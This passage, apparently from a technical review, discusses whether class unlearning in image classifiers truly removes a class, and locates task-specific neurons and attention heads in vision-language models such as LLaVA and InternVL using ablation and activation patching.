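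A stricter test showed a clearer difference between edited and retrained networks. Habbati and colleagues averaged the last hidden layer's activity over five images of the forgotten class, then checked whether other images of that class were closer to this average than to the averages for other classes. On CIFAR-10, 93.2% were closer after SalUn, compared with 41.5% in a retrained network and 25.5% in an untrained one. The edited network still kept the class in a compact, separate cluster.

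On CIFAR-100, where classes are more alike, recovery depended on which layers had changed. It was about 25% after SalUn, the same as in a retrained network, but 59% when only the earlier layers had changed. Linear probes recognized the class just over 92% of the time in both cases. Changing the late layers thus affected how the class was arranged in the last hidden layer but did not erase the class.

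*Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) argues that a class still detectable in shallow layers need not be a concern, because many classes share the features in those layers, but that a class still detectable in deep layers has not really been removed. The results for retrained networks count against the claim about deep layers, since a class can be readable in the last hidden layer of a network that never learned it. Confidence is hard to interpret for the same reason. Dehghani and colleagues found that when edited networks assigned images of the forgotten class to other classes, they did so with much less confidence than they had for genuine members of those classes. The low confidence could be a trace of the forgotten class, but a network never trained on zebras might also be unsure whether to label one a horse.

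### Tasks in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer written questions about images, and recent work has searched them for parts that serve particular tasks. A vision transformer, often one trained to match images with captions, turns the image into tokens. A small network converts these tokens into a form that a large language model can process alongside the words of the question, and the language model writes the answer. Unlike supervised classifiers, these models have no fixed list of classes and no output unit for each class. They use the same weights to name objects, read signs or write captions, depending on the prompt. The experiments mostly intervene in the language model, and they compare tasks, each of which covers many classes.

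Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, looked for neurons that matter to four tasks, using the same 12,000 photos for each. They first found the attention heads, the parallel parts of each attention step, whose disruption most damaged a task. They then ranked the neurons in the fully connected steps by how much their support for the correct answer fell when those heads were disrupted, and switched off the top 1%.

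**Relative loss of performance (%) after switching off neurons, from Wang and colleagues**

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B, top 1% | LLaVA-1.5-7B, random | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, top 1% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 27.30 | 0.85 | 36.50 | 2.45 |
| Reading text | 19.00 | 1.62 | 21.00 | 1.98 |
| Writing captions | 19.80 | 2.30 | 24.80 | 3.30 |
| Matching images to text | 7.43 | 0.06 | 5.35 | 0.15 |
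| Average | 18.38 | 1.21 | 21.91 | 1.97 |

These are relative losses. LLaVA normally answers about 65% of the questions correctly, so losing 27.3% of that leaves it at about 47%. Choosing neurons by average activity did only about half as much damage across the four tasks, which agrees with the finding in ResNet-50 that the most active units are often not the most important ones.

The table shows that a small set of neurons matters a great deal to each task, but not that each set serves only one task. Many neurons were in the top 1% for several tasks. Wang and colleagues grouped the neurons by how many tasks they served and found that disrupting shared neurons did more damage than disrupting those specific to one task, especially if question answering was among the shared tasks. Differences in group size could distort this comparison, but it does not support the idea that each task has a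 separate part of the network.

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, compared classification with object localization, which here means giving the coordinates of a box around an object. They studied two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a newer model, InternVL-3.5. For 50 photos, they made a copy with the object painted out. They then used activation patching, one attention head at a time, from the original photo to the copy, and measured how much of the lost ability to give the right answer came back:

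share restored = (P without object − P after patching) / (P without object − P with object)

P is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the correct answer a higher probability. A share of 1 means the head alone restores the answer.

Most heads restored almost nothing. For both tasks, the heads that mattered were mainly in layers 11 to 16 of LLaVA and 16 to 22 of InternVL. Object localization depended on a more concentrated set, while classification used a broader set spread across earlier and intermediate layers. Consistent with this, a separate experiment found that blocking attention to the object in several layers at once did much more damage than blocking it in single layers, especially to classification. The model therefore seems to collect information about an object's identity over several layers.

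The researchers describe the main heads for classification and for drawing boxes as largely distinct. The ten most important heads for each task had only one or two in common, but the top 50 had 15 to 20 in common, depending on the model. Each model has over 1,000 heads, so two random sets of 50 would share only about two. The tasks are also linked, because switching off the heads most important for classification greatly reduced accuracy at drawing boxes. Schaumlöffel and colleagues conclude that the model first identifies an object and then works out its extent.

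The broad spread of heads for classification is an average over many kinds of object. The network could use the same wide set of heads for every kind, or some heads for dogs and others for buses. To tell which, the share restored would have to be calculated separately for each kind of object, and 50 photos are too few for that.
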